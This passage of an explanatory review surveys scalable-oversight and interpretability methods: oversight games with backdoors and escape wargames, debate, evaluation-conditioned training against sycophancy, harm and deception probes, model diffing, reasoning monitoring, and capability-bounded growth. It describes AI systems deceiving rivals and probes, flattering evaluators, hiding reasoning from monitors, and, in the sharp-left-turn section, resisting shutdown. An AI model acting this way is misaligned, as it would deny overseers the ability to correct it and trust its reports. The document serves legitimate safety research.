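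Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified. They prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and the backdoors were short enough that people could often spot them. In the wargame, a third model decided whether the escape succeeded, but describing an escape well is different from carrying one out. The calculation also treats the links as independent, whereas an early mistake in a real chain could make later mistakes more likely.

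Winning an oversight game, for example by finding a backdoor in a program, doesn't make the losing model a reliable overseer of the next model in the chain. The calculation assumes that the developer can somehow turn every win into a trustworthy model. The games also had no human overseers, so the percentages are best read as a comparison between kinds of oversight.

### Debate and assisted critique

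Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't check an answer alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. With the pump software, one model could argue that the code is safe while the other looked for the line that sends two chemicals down one pipe. The engineer would then have to check only that line.

In the 2025 experiments, judges with greater general ability did better on three of four question sets, and on the main set, stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. This suggests that a capable judge might cope with very persuasive debaters, but a judge much weaker than the debaters does little better than chance. The experiments also rest on the assumption that the debaters compete, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Some false positions may also be easier to argue for than true ones.

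In assisted critique, a model points out possible faults in another model's work and a person decides whether they are real. Wen and colleagues criticize most research on helping human judges, including work on debate and test writing, for not testing its methods on errors that mislead people. They name a 2022 study of model-written critiques as an exception. Such tests matter because a critic that catches ordinary bugs could still miss the ones that training has made hard to see.

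Adding more critics, however clever, doesn't help if the material they read can't settle the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a scientific paper that cites another. A perfectly formatted reference could point to a real paper or an invented one, and critics who read only the citing paper would see the same text in both cases, so somebody has to search the literature. Li, Liu and colleagues prove the general version for monitors that read only a system's own record. If two situations would leave the same record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, no such monitor can be right about both. Similarly, a debate about the pump software's code can't settle a question that depends on how someone has connected the pipes.

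### Telling the model how good its overseer was

Debate and critique are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the judgements will be flawed and tell the model about the flaws. During training, each prompt describes whoever is evaluating the answer. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model has learned how its behaviour should depend on the description, and can work out what a better evaluator would want.

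This is attractive because a developer often knows more about the overseer's weaknesses than about whether any particular answer is correct. For example, a developer who might not know which pump programs contain faults would still know that the rater had ten minutes and ran three tests.

In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on political writing in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. With the new method, each prompt named the style. At test time it said "unbiased", a label the model had never seen in training. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether answers to paired prompts from opposite political sides were even-handed:

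| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with labels in random order | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the biased data. Random labels made no difference, so the benefit came from what the labels meant, not from the extra words in the prompt. The grader and the model that generated the training data came from the same model family, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative.

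The other experiment was about flattery. A model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing with the user, where *s* measured how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator whom flattery couldn't sway at all.

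With this method, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average across nine runs, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it remained sycophantic.

The arithmetic test is easier than it looks, because the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen in training. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more by telling the truth, so training already included many evaluators who rewarded honesty. The political experiment is better evidence because none of its training examples came from an even-handed evaluator, although the model could already write even-handedly before that training.

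Harris and colleagues present work that people can't judge as a motivation for the method, but neither experiment involved such work. To use the method on the pump software, a developer would have to describe the raters' weaknesses accurately, including any that nobody had noticed. If the raters tended to trust tidy code and the description covered only their lack of time, the model could still learn that tidy code is good.

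## Interpretability checks: whether a detector keeps its meaning as the model changes

A developer who can't trust the raters, and can't list all their weaknesses, could look inside the model instead. The cleaning assistant may have an internal feature for toxic fumes. If the developer found that feature and confirmed that it had the same function in the next version, they would have some reason to think the correction to the bleach answer still worked, even on questions no rater could judge. The impossibility theorem about the SmartVault doesn't rule out this approach, provided the detector keeps its meaning.

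A detector can lose its meaning in two ways. It may stop firing when it should, for example if a detector for dangerous fumes does not fire when the new assistant plans to mix bleach with acid. Or it may keep firing, but on something else, such as any question that mentions bleach. Labelled examples usually expose the first failure, but they can miss the second if every dangerous example mentions bleach.

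### A harm probe applied to the next model

The simplest detector is a probe. When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The developer records one layer's activations for prompts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, then fits a weight for each number so that unsafe prompts get high scores:

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a developer can keep using the same weights when a new model replaces the old one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, he:

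1. ran 450 prompts through the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and reduced each prompt to 4,096 numbers
2. fitted the probe on most of the prompts, holding back one family of related prompts at a time for testing
3. ran the same prompts through two successors, Meta's chat version and a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training the base model on examples from its stronger R1 model (a process called distillation)
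4. scored the successors' activations with the old weights

The prompts pair harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. Tsatsos measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. He repeated the test on three of Alibaba's Qwen models:

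| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Old probe, chat model | New probe, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

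The old probes lost at most 0.011, and several did better on the successor than on the model they came from. Refitting helped a little in every case.

The old probes worked even though the models' representation of harm had moved. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model, and found that it had turned by 17° to 35°. A turn of that size only modestly reduces the separation a probe measures. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts are 2 units apart, exactly along the direction the probe measures. If that direction turns by 30° in the next model, the probe still measures a gap of 2 × cos 30°, or about 1.73. On the distilled models, the real probes lost less than this calculation predicts. In the distilled Llama model, the old probe was predicted to keep 82% of the separation that a new probe could find, and it kept 88%. On the chat models, some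 probes lost less than predicted and others lost more.

Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, turned by similar amounts. So a developer who compared the directions in two models and treated a 35° turn as a sign of failure would have discarded probes that still worked. Testing the probe directly on the new model is safer.

But a developer also has to choose a cut-off score above which a prompt counts as unsafe, and the AUC doesn't depend on that choice. Tsatsos tried the probes on a second collection of prompts, which included requests that sound harmful but that the collection's moderation had judged safe. With the default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Their AUC on this collection had barely fallen for any model and had risen for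 two, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the same cut-off now flagged more of the safe requests.

Changing the prompts had a larger effect than changing the model. When Tsatsos set the cut-off to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection, the same cut-off caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second. A developer who reuses a probe therefore needs new labelled prompts to reset the cut-off, which is a small amount of re-specification.

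### When the next model has a different ancestor

All these successors came from the same base model as the probe, and none had changed through reinforcement learning alone. The models of that kind that Tsatsos found had activations almost identical to the base model's, so they were no use as a test. He also mentions Anthropic's 2024 work on models with hidden triggers, where a detector carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

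A developer who trains a new base model from scratch can't expect an old probe's weights to work, because the new model's activations may use different coordinates or even contain a different number of values. One solution is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, much as de Blanc's φ connects two corridors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes this way from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but those for programming code and language identification worked poorly until the researchers refitted them. Both models are tiny by current standards, and refitting requires labels, which the developer may not have for the concepts that matter most.

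### Truth carries over better than refusal

Base models already represent a good deal about the world before anyone trains them to be assistants. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its later versions to find out which internal directions survive that training. They fitted truth probes on true and false statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly:

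| Topic tested | Base model's probe on the base model | Base model's probe on the chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 95.91 | 94.65 |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.16 | 98.94 | 95.18 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 92.18 | 88.73 |
| Classes of animal | 97.20 | 96.46 | 98.75 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 95.13 | 96.18 |
| General facts | 77.05 | 80.86 | 82.47 |

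The old probe matched or beat the chat model's own probe on half the topics, and the largest loss was 2.29 percentage points.

Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had much less effect on the chat model than the chat model's own. The researchers computed each model's direction as the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they added the chat model's own direction to its activations, it refused all of the harmless requests. With the base model's direction, it refused only 8%. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%.

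The old detector still worked for telling true statements from false ones, which a model learns mostly by predicting text and which later training had left alone. But the old refusal direction mostly failed, and refusing harmful requests is a behaviour that developers meant to change through training. To know whether a correction still works, a developer would have to find the change it made inside the model, then look for that change again in each later version.

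### New kinds of statement

A detector must also work on sentences unlike those used to fit it. Suppose a probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true. It might be detecting truth, or only that Paris and France are associated. Testing it on "Paris is not in France" can distinguish the two, because the names are still associated but the statement is false.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B. They passed on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in that model's chat version. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, which could make the check easier. But a probe passed if its AUC was above 0.5, so a pass could mean it did only slightly better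 than guessing.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on statements joined by "and" or "or". Probes fitted on simple statements passed on every topic, though they did worse on "or" statements in three topics. To check that the probes weren't finding a truth direction where none existed, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers. The AUC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

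A more practical test used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct, compared with 55.29% of all answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. That could be useful in a trivia game, but a filter for the pump software would have to catch far more than a third of the faults.

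A change of subject may matter less if the format stays the same. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) took probes trained on a general exam with four answer choices and applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions in the same format. The probes' accuracy was 67.77% for DeepSeek's R1 and 50.74% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and training them further on the new questions added at most 0.21 percentage points. But the further training used only 19 questions, so a probe built for the new exam might still do better.

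Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may capture what people widely accept as well as what is true. The two hardly differ on questions about cities and animals, but on a question where people are wrong, a probe for accepted belief would behave like the human simulator in the SmartVault example.

### A truth probe that was tracking something else

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that makes this kind of confusion easy to see. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell the true number to an ally and the false one to a rival. Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies. Her labels could mean either the true number or the number the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same with allies, although they always differ with rivals.

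Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards until it lied to a rival every time. A truth probe fitted on conversations with an ally then had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The same probe had an AUC of 0.994 as a detector of the number the model was supposed to give. The two figures must add up to 1 because the labels are opposites. A developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

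When he fitted a new probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it had an AUC of 1.000, so the true number was still easy to find in the model's activations. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may have detected only a stored copy of it, which is much easier than detecting something the model has worked out.

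The backwards result didn't occur with two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was. Their ally-fitted probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival conversations. A developer can't use the labels from ally conversations to predict which kind of probe she will get.

Jayabahu's remedy requires conversations in which the model lies and the researcher knows the truth. Such conversations are easy to produce in a game with a secret number. The SmartVault's owner would need labelled examples of thefts that fool her, but she can't label them because she doesn't know they are thefts.

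The experiment also complicates the advice to refit the probe for each new model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen different sets of instructions without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each set had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, as if some instructions had reversed how the model represents truth. A single probe, fitted under another set of instructions and never refitted, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. With one set of instructions, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

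So a developer should keep the old probe and run it alongside the refitted one. If they disagree, the developer needs to investigate, but the disagreement alone doesn't establish which is right. The model's weights stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the fixed probe had an advantage it would lose if the model changed.

Deception probes can also respond to something other than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on examples in one neutral style relied on shortcuts that failed when the style changed. Adding examples in four other styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on styles they hadn't been trained on. Some of the probes detected that the prompt had told the model to deceive, whether or not the model succeeded in deceiving anyone. Such a probe might still usefully warn of instructions to deceive, but it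 couldn't confirm that a particular answer was honest.

Tsatsos found a milder version of the problem in the harm probes. On the prompts written to share alarming words, the probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the text, which had an AUC of 0.728. On the second collection, the text classifier reached 0.640 and one of the probes only 0.669. The probes were therefore partly detecting how a request sounds. Running a text classifier alongside every probe takes very little extra work and would show when examining the model's internals has added nothing.

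### Comparing two models feature by feature

A probe detects only the concept that someone chose to label. To find changes nobody anticipated, researchers use model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. People or other models then infer what each direction represents from the text that activates it.

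Results depend heavily on whether the researcher compares raw activations or dictionary features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples for each of three tasks and 50 examples for a fourth. Similarity was measured as the cosine of the angle between old and new activations, which is 1 if they point the same way. After training on a logical reasoning task, the raw activations in a late layer had a similarity of 0.960, but the similarity was 0.557 when both sets were translated into dictionary features. After training the model to refuse harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

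Chopra takes the lower figures as evidence of a real change that raw activation similarity doesn't show. That seems partly right. High raw similarity isn't very reassuring, because a few very large values can dominate it. But the dictionary came from the original model, and its features switch on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can turn a feature on or off. A similarity of 0.557 could mean that the model's concepts have changed, or that the old dictionary now describes them poorly.

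Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided part of this problem by fitting one dictionary of features to activations from the original model and all its later versions together. They followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The features changed gradually, and only about ten changed a lot in the late layer they studied most. Training strengthened features for things like paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, and weakened others, including one for the objects and units in a problem.

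To check whether these features mattered, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the original model's activations. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after the real training. The short run of reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught this model how to present its answers. After another 2,000 training steps, the model also became somewhat better at finding the right answer.

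A detector built on the weakened units feature would have fired less after training, even though the model was scoring higher on the problems, so a drop in firing doesn't show that a model has lost a concept. The method also needs a new dictionary for each new version of the model, because a dictionary fitted to earlier versions may have no entry for a concept that first appears in the latest one.

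Another tool, the crosscoder, is meant to identify such new concepts directly. It learns a shared list of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the older model has shrunk to zero, the concept appears to be new. Researchers had found many such features in chat models, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most of the ones they examined in Gemma 2 2B were false alarms.

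The method penalises long directions, so it can shrink the older model's direction to nothing when the concept is present but weak. It can also describe one concept in two ways. If the older model's activations for "toxic fumes" can be rebuilt from its features for "poison" and "gas", the crosscoder might list "toxic fumes" as new even though the older model already represented it. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features, removed most of these errors. The features still listed as new included some for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing.

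*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions of the tool on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered in narrow ways. The new version found a feature explaining the altered behaviour for each of the ten models. An earlier design did so for six, and two standard versions did so for five and four. These are good results for a search where someone already knows what to look for. The developer of an ordinary new model doesn't know how many changes there are, so she can't tell whether the tool has found them all.

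Crosscoders can also compare models with no common ancestor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Crosscoders could therefore help when old probe weights are useless, but the developer would need to train one for each new pair of models and then interpret the results.

### Concepts that people don't have

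People can build a fumes detector because they already have the concept of toxic fumes. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, pointed out that ordinary probes can find only categories that someone defined in advance. They told a classifier which phrases were names or similar expressions, then let it divide them into as many as 32 groups without saying what the groups should be. In ELMo, an early language model, people formed their own group. In BERT, a Google model from the same period, they were grouped with countries and nationalities. Both models also grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second", and separately from larger numbers. A probe for "person" might have worked on either model without revealing that BERT grouped people differently.

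People can recognise those groups once they see them. A harder case is a concept that helps a system do something better than any person can. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's internal activations along its preferred line of play with those along worse lines, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two.

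Most directions found this way would be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that they could describe well using patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to estimate how well the method would work in general, but the result counts against the idea that a superhuman system's concepts must be beyond human understanding.

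Chess is a favourable case because the rules are fixed, a strong program can tell good moves from bad, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. An overseer learning a new concept from pump software would have no comparable way to check their answers. Even a grandmaster who has learned to choose the right move might not know what the concept includes, and so might be unable to say whether a later version of AlphaZero used the same one.

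Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people should invent words for machine concepts instead of forcing those concepts into existing vocabulary. To show how this could work, they added new words to a language model and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

A shared word would let an overseer refer to something that old instructions can't express, but both demonstrations concern properties that people could already measure. The word's meaning also depends on the rest of the model, so further training could change the word's effect without changing its spelling. A developer would have to test each new word on every version of the model, as she would test a probe, and people would need to relearn any word whose meaning had changed.

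### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems the easiest thing to inspect, because an overseer can read it without fitting a probe or interpreting a dictionary. If the cleaning assistant wrote that it expected the mixture to give off chlorine but that the user probably wouldn't notice, a rater who knew no chemistry could see the problem.

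The words in a model's reasoning can also change meaning. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model used familiar words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unfamiliar ways in its reasoning. A reader can guess that "watchers" means whoever might be checking the model's work, but some passages are much harder to follow. In one respect, such words are more of a problem than invented ones, because an overseer may assume they have their ordinary meaning and not notice that she has misunderstood.

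Training can cause this drift if it rewards the final answer but not reasoning that people can follow. A developer could collect the odd words from each new model, guess what they mean, and test each guess by changing the word and observing what the model does next. Like the dictionary of features, this glossary would go out of date as training continued.

A model that writes clear English could still leave out important parts of its reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, so developers can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work as well on its successor. They could measure how well it works by giving each new model tasks in which they know what misbehaviour looks like, and counting how often someone who reads only the reasoning catches it. The tasks would also have to change, since a more capable model may need to write down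 less of its reasoning to complete the old ones.

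## Bounded capability growth: improving only as fast as the system can be checked

Refitting probes and testing monitors on every new model takes time, and the next model may arrive before anyone has finished. Under bounded capability growth, developers would keep each improvement small enough for overseers to check before the next one begins.

Suppose the developer of the cleaning assistant makes each version only slightly better at chemistry and programming than the last. The raters can still judge nearly everything it does. Its concepts have probably changed little, so most old corrections still apply, and the raters can replace the ones that don't. The developer repeats this process, hoping the assistant can improve a great deal while its corrections stay nearly up to date.

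This argument has four premises:

- Developers can measure capability, so they know how big a step is.
- The things overseers care about change gradually when measured capability does.
- Small errors in renewing corrections don't build up over many steps.
- Developers will wait for the checks to finish.

### How much changes between reviews

METR measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months, although the institute's figure was for tasks completed 80% of the time. METR's own estimates in January 2026 were about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three months for the period since 2024. A horizon that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*D*) in *m* months:

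| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly reviews, for example from two-hour tasks to sixteen-hour ones. Between quarterly reviews, they grow from two hours to about three hours and 20 minutes. An engineer who could check the two-hour programs could probably check the slightly longer ones too.

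The horizon also keeps growing during a review if development continues. In a month-long review, it would grow by nearly a fifth before the overseers reached a conclusion. If growth speeds up, reviews on fixed dates cover larger and larger steps. If the doubling time fell to two months, a developer would have to review every six weeks to keep each step at 1.7-fold.

### Whether small errors add up

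More reviews give people more chances to make mistakes. The raters may make a small error when they renew a correction, and the next review then starts from the wrong version. A commenter in a forum discussion pointed out that an AI that kept 95% of its goals in each round of self-improvement would have about 0.6% of them left after 100 rounds.

Smaller steps help only if they reduce the errors in each step by more than enough to make up for the extra steps. The table below uses made-up numbers for a system whose horizon doubles three times in a year. It adds up the share of corrections lost in every review:

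| How losses depend on the step | 1 review a year | 4 reviews a year | 12 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per review, however small the step | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| 2% per doubling | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2% times the square of the number of doublings | 18% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The small-steps argument depends on something like the bottom row. That is plausible for the raters' ability to judge, because people make few mistakes on work close to what they know and many on work far beyond it. The top row may better describe what happens when each new group of raters reinterprets "unsafe" slightly. Comparing every new model with the original labelled examples, as Armstrong recommends, would limit this drift, but those examples provide little guidance on work that no earlier model could do.

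### An overseer that grows with the system

Even with quarterly reviews, the assistant's horizon grows eightfold in a year, and the raters' ability doesn't. Small steps therefore only postpone the capability gap unless the overseer improves as well. Christiano's proposal for this is iterated amplification, which uses each version of a system to help people oversee the next. With the pump software, it would work like this:

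1. An engineer splits a hard question about the code into parts, such as which lines open which valve, and gives each part to a copy of the current assistant.
2. She combines their answers into a judgement that neither she nor one assistant could have reached alone.
3. The developer trains a new assistant to reproduce the whole team's judgements quickly, or uses those judgements to reward it.
4. The engineer gets copies of the new assistant and starts again with harder questions.

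Suppose an assistant can do what the engineer could do in an hour, and every question splits neatly into ten parts. The engineer and ten assistants can then handle ten hours' worth of work. An assistant trained to match that team can do the same work alone, and the engineer and ten copies of it can handle 100 hours' worth. The overseer is always the whole team, so it should stay stronger than the single assistant it is training. A chain of overseers, by contrast, relies on one trusted model at each step.

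Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the design in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The system learned to solve small algorithmic problems without seeing the correct answers, but a program that knew how to split the problems stood in for the person. It is much less clear whether people can split up real work this well. A fault in the pump software might lie in how two valves interact, and an engineer who saw only separate answers about each valve could miss it. She also has to divide the work into questions she can ask and understand. If the assistant judges pumps using concepts she doesn't have, her questions can't refer to them. Mistakes can accumulate here too, because each new assistant learns from a team of previous ones.

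### Measuring the size of a step

The arithmetic above assumes people can keep measuring the task horizon. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and METR had already estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a model's horizon rose from 20 to 40 hours, a developer using these tasks might not be able to tell.

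OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't need longer and longer tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by how well they predict text. Developers can test a base model, the product of a long first stage of training called pretraining, on *N* tokens it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. If they use natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the right token is e to the power of minus the score:

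| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An upgraded later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more major abilities in that last range but doesn't know what they will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Developers could therefore use a limit on perplexity to decide when to stop and examine a model, but the limit wouldn't show which abilities to look for.

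Perplexity is a seriously incomplete measure of capability. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, and he expects smaller reductions to bring larger increases in ability as models approach it. A given reduction in perplexity would then increase capability more in a model closer to that limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so perplexity would not have reflected much of the progress between them.

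Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4. If one treats it as a single token and the other as two, they score 1.4 and 0.7 per token. Measuring the loss per character would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to measure it on. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's figures.

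### The sharp left turn

Even if measured capability grows smoothly, its effect on corrections might be abrupt. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that at some point an AI will generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats. He argues that its alignment won't carry over to these fields along with its capabilities, and he calls this the sharp left turn.

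His reason is that many kinds of training tend to teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because those lessons have a simple structure, as arithmetic does. A system can use the same skills to pursue almost any goal, so nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goal its developers intended. Better thinking can even undermine a correction, because a system that plans well is more likely to notice that, like the diamond maker, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

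Soares imagines a team that trains an AI in video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game. It learns this so easily that the team concludes alignment isn't very hard. When the AI later becomes capable far outside its training, its training in judging probabilities still works, but its training to accept shutdown doesn't. He compares this to evolution, which selected for people who passed on their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire. Once people understood the connection between sex and reproduction, they invented contraception.

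He expects tests to look reassuring before the turn, so every quarterly review up to then could go well. But this objection combines the claim that capabilities carry over better than alignment with the claim that overseers won't see the problem in time. If only the first is true, small steps could still work, because overseers would see corrections start to weaken and could renew them. The method fails if the change is so abrupt that it happens between two reviews, or if the system hides it.

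Soares uses another comparison to evolution to argue for abrupt capability growth. On measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, life on Earth improved much faster once humans began to build machines. Critics reply that natural selection didn't optimise very intelligently, or that humans surpassed other animals because of culture, which AI systems already learn from.

Others doubt that evolution is the right comparison for alignment. Developers choose what a system learns from and how to reward it, so a person's upbringing may be a closer analogy. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably still want dogs to exist after becoming immensely powerful. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that power by itself makes values alien. But the brain's reward system stays much the same throughout a person's life, and nobody has ever become so much more capable than everyone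 else that we could see whether the values they grew up with would last.

Some also argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities, partly because it is often easier to recognise a good outcome than to bring one about. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both positions and is mostly pessimistic by the end. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI and how much it acts on its own. Bounded growth seems to depend mainly on supervision. People can keep correcting a system as it enters a new field if they can judge its work there, which is the same problem as in the pump software example.

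### What recent trends show about abruptness

The task horizon grew steadily enough for METR to fit a trend to it, and the main change in recent years is that it has grown faster. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is also faster growth rather than a sudden break. OpenAI similarly reports that its loss curve steepened in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, the company attributes the steepening mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation.

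Particular abilities can still appear suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when, after one upgrade, they began answering long-standing questions one after another. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of such proofs. At 95% per step, it will complete about 36%. Steady improvement in each step would therefore look sudden to anyone who counted only finished proofs.

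That explanation doesn't help the overseer much, because the new proofs still arrive suddenly even if the cause is gradual. Between one quarterly review and the next, a model could go from almost no original results to more than anyone has time to check. The average horizon could hide this jump, since it combines many tasks.

None of these trends directly tests the sharp left turn, which concerns whether corrections survive a gain in capability. A better test would measure the same corrections before and after each upgrade. Soares says that a model's ability to answer moral questions is little evidence either way. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He says he could also imagine revising his view if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

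### Thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its safeguard requirements on the harm a model could cause. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

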